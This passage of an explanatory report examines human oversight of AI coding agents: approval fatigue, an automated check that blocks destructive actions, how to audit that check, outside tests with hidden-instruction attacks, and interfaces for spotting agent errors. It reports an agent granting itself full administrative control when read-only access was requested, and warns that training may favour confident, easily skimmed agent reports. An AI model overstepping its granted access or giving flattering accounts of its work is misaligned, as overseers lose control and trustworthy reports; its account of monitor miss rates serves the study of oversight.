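2. Agents produce more material than a person can follow and ask for approval again and again. People respond with shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests.
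3. People who no longer do the work themselves lose the skill and awareness they need to judge it.
4. If developers treat the approvals of tired people as a sign of success, training may favour agents whose reports are confident and easy to skim.

The trial supports the second step, at least within a single session. Evidence for a lasting loss of skill is more indirect and comes from older kinds of automation, people's own reports and other uses of AI. For example, one experiment found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but it cannot show whether an engineer will overlook a dangerous command after a year with an agent. Mitchell and colleagues present the fourth step as a potential feedback loop, and it is best read as a warning to developers.

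Mitchell and colleagues want reviewers to record their own view before they see the agent's, to review related actions in batches, and to do some of the underlying work regularly without AI. They want employers to schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks, stop rewarding volume of output, and plant known errors in an agent's work to see whether the reviewer notices. Anthropic's trial did this once to each tester. Employers who did it routinely would know when a reviewer needs a rest, but Mitchell and colleagues accept that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance.

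Mitchell and colleagues argue that people may not adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. They partly accept that better tools will help, but doubt that any interface can make up for long hours or a lack of expertise. They also argue that the prospect of well-aligned AI does not remove the need for oversight, because nobody has yet demonstrated such systems and safety rules still require it.

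### The case for fewer requests

If people approve nearly everything, designers could stop asking them to approve routine actions. Anthropic did this in August 2026, when it made an automated check the default on most individual and team plans. The check reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's systems. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user.

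In one case at Anthropic, an employee asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control. The check detected the mismatch. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reports that Anthropic staff told him almost everyone there uses the automated mode.

Some limits are fixed. For example, the check in automatic mode never approves sending a user's code or passwords to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do that has to leave automatic mode or run the command themselves. Fixed limits let people rely on what the agent will not do without having to predict its every step.

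*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that less supervision during a task shifts work to setting the agent's authority beforehand and validating the results afterwards. It recommends saving human attention for moments of high uncertainty and for actions that are consequential, hard to reverse or likely to affect other people. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly accepts that people cannot approve every action in a long chain. It calls for approval points that match the risk, with looser requirements for agents that have proved reliable.

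Mitchell and colleagues also recommend limiting what agents may do without approval and automating checks that need no judgement. The two sides therefore disagree less about routine commands than about the people who still oversee the agents. Sending these people fewer approval requests demands less of their attention but does not help them keep their skills.

Software also has to recognise which decisions need a person's confirmation. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces a test of this ability, built from real coding sessions in which users objected to something the agent had done. An automated monitor is given the session up to the objection and has to identify the decision that the agent should have asked the user to confirm. In one example, an agent that is cleaning up deletes saved data the user wanted to keep. A check based only on the command's effects might classify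 it as harmless, because whether the deletion is a mistake depends on what this user wanted.

### Who checks the automated reviewer

The automated check missed 110 dangerous commands that the testers also approved. Once people stop reviewing individual commands, someone has to find out how many dangerous ones get through.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into layers. Real-time overseers correct individual outputs, systemic overseers look for patterns across many tasks and redesign the system, and compliance overseers enforce laws and contracts. Automated review takes over much of the real-time work, leaving people to judge the automated reviewer by its record.

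Reading a random sample of its decisions is a poor way to do this. Suppose agents take 100,000 actions, of which 100 are dangerous, and the check blocks 89 of those and nothing else. The other 11 are scattered among 99,911 permitted actions. A person who reads 1,000 of these will on average find:

1,000 × 11 / 99,911 = 0.11 dangerous actions

About nine in ten such audits would find nothing. If testers instead planted 200 dangerous commands, a check with the same miss rate would let about 22 through, enough to reveal the weakness. But this test can reveal only the kinds of failure that the testers thought to include.

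Outside testers may think of other attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the check with artificial attacks. After Anthropic strengthened it, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12 to 7 per cent, including a set that Anthropic never saw. In another outside test, none of 720 attempts to hijack three Claude models with hidden instructions succeeded while the check was on. This is weak evidence of how well the check works, because only 0.09 per cent of attempts succeeded against the company's latest models without it.

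If the check blocks an agent three times in a row, or 20 times in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user to approve its actions. Much as in Bainbridge's ironies, a user who has seen few requests for weeks then has to judge them in a session that has already gone wrong. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

When several agents share a job, each may have its own reviewer while nobody monitors the job as a whole. The Singapore document assigns responsibility for monitoring the whole job to whoever operates the software that coordinates the agents.

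### Interfaces for finding errors

People who no longer approve each step still have to judge the result. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of how well they do so, with 12 participants in each. In the first, employees of a large technology company used the standard Magentic-UI display, which lists the agent's plan, actions and summaries beside screenshots. They ran three tasks at once and found the display wordy and repetitive. Apart from runs that ended in technical trouble or ran out of time, person and agent together got the following wrong:

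| Task | Wrong results |
| --- | --- |
| Put a particular pizza in a shopping cart | 1 of 9 |
| List all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site | 5 of 10 |
| Work out a family's savings from annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished task. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a display of the task's requirements. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's method was reasonable. For the aquarium passes, an agent could look up the prices and do the arithmetic correctly but charge for a two-year-old who gets in free. A flowchart would make its method look sound, while a list of requirements would prompt the user to check each child's age.

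For the third study, the researchers built a new interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. With only 12 participants, the study may have been too small to detect a modest gain in accuracy. The extra confidence is a greater concern, since a confident user has less reason to check again.

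Studies show that programmers do little checking without such help. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite interviews in which 17 developers described their oversight as spot checks and rules of thumb, and a study in which four engineers became less engaged as a task went on.

People will still need to review agents' work as models improve, because they change their minds about what they want. Participants in the first Magentic-UI study changed what they counted as a correct answer while the agent was working. An operator who asked for one map of the season's sonar data may realise only after seeing it that fishermen need a separate map of the wrecks.
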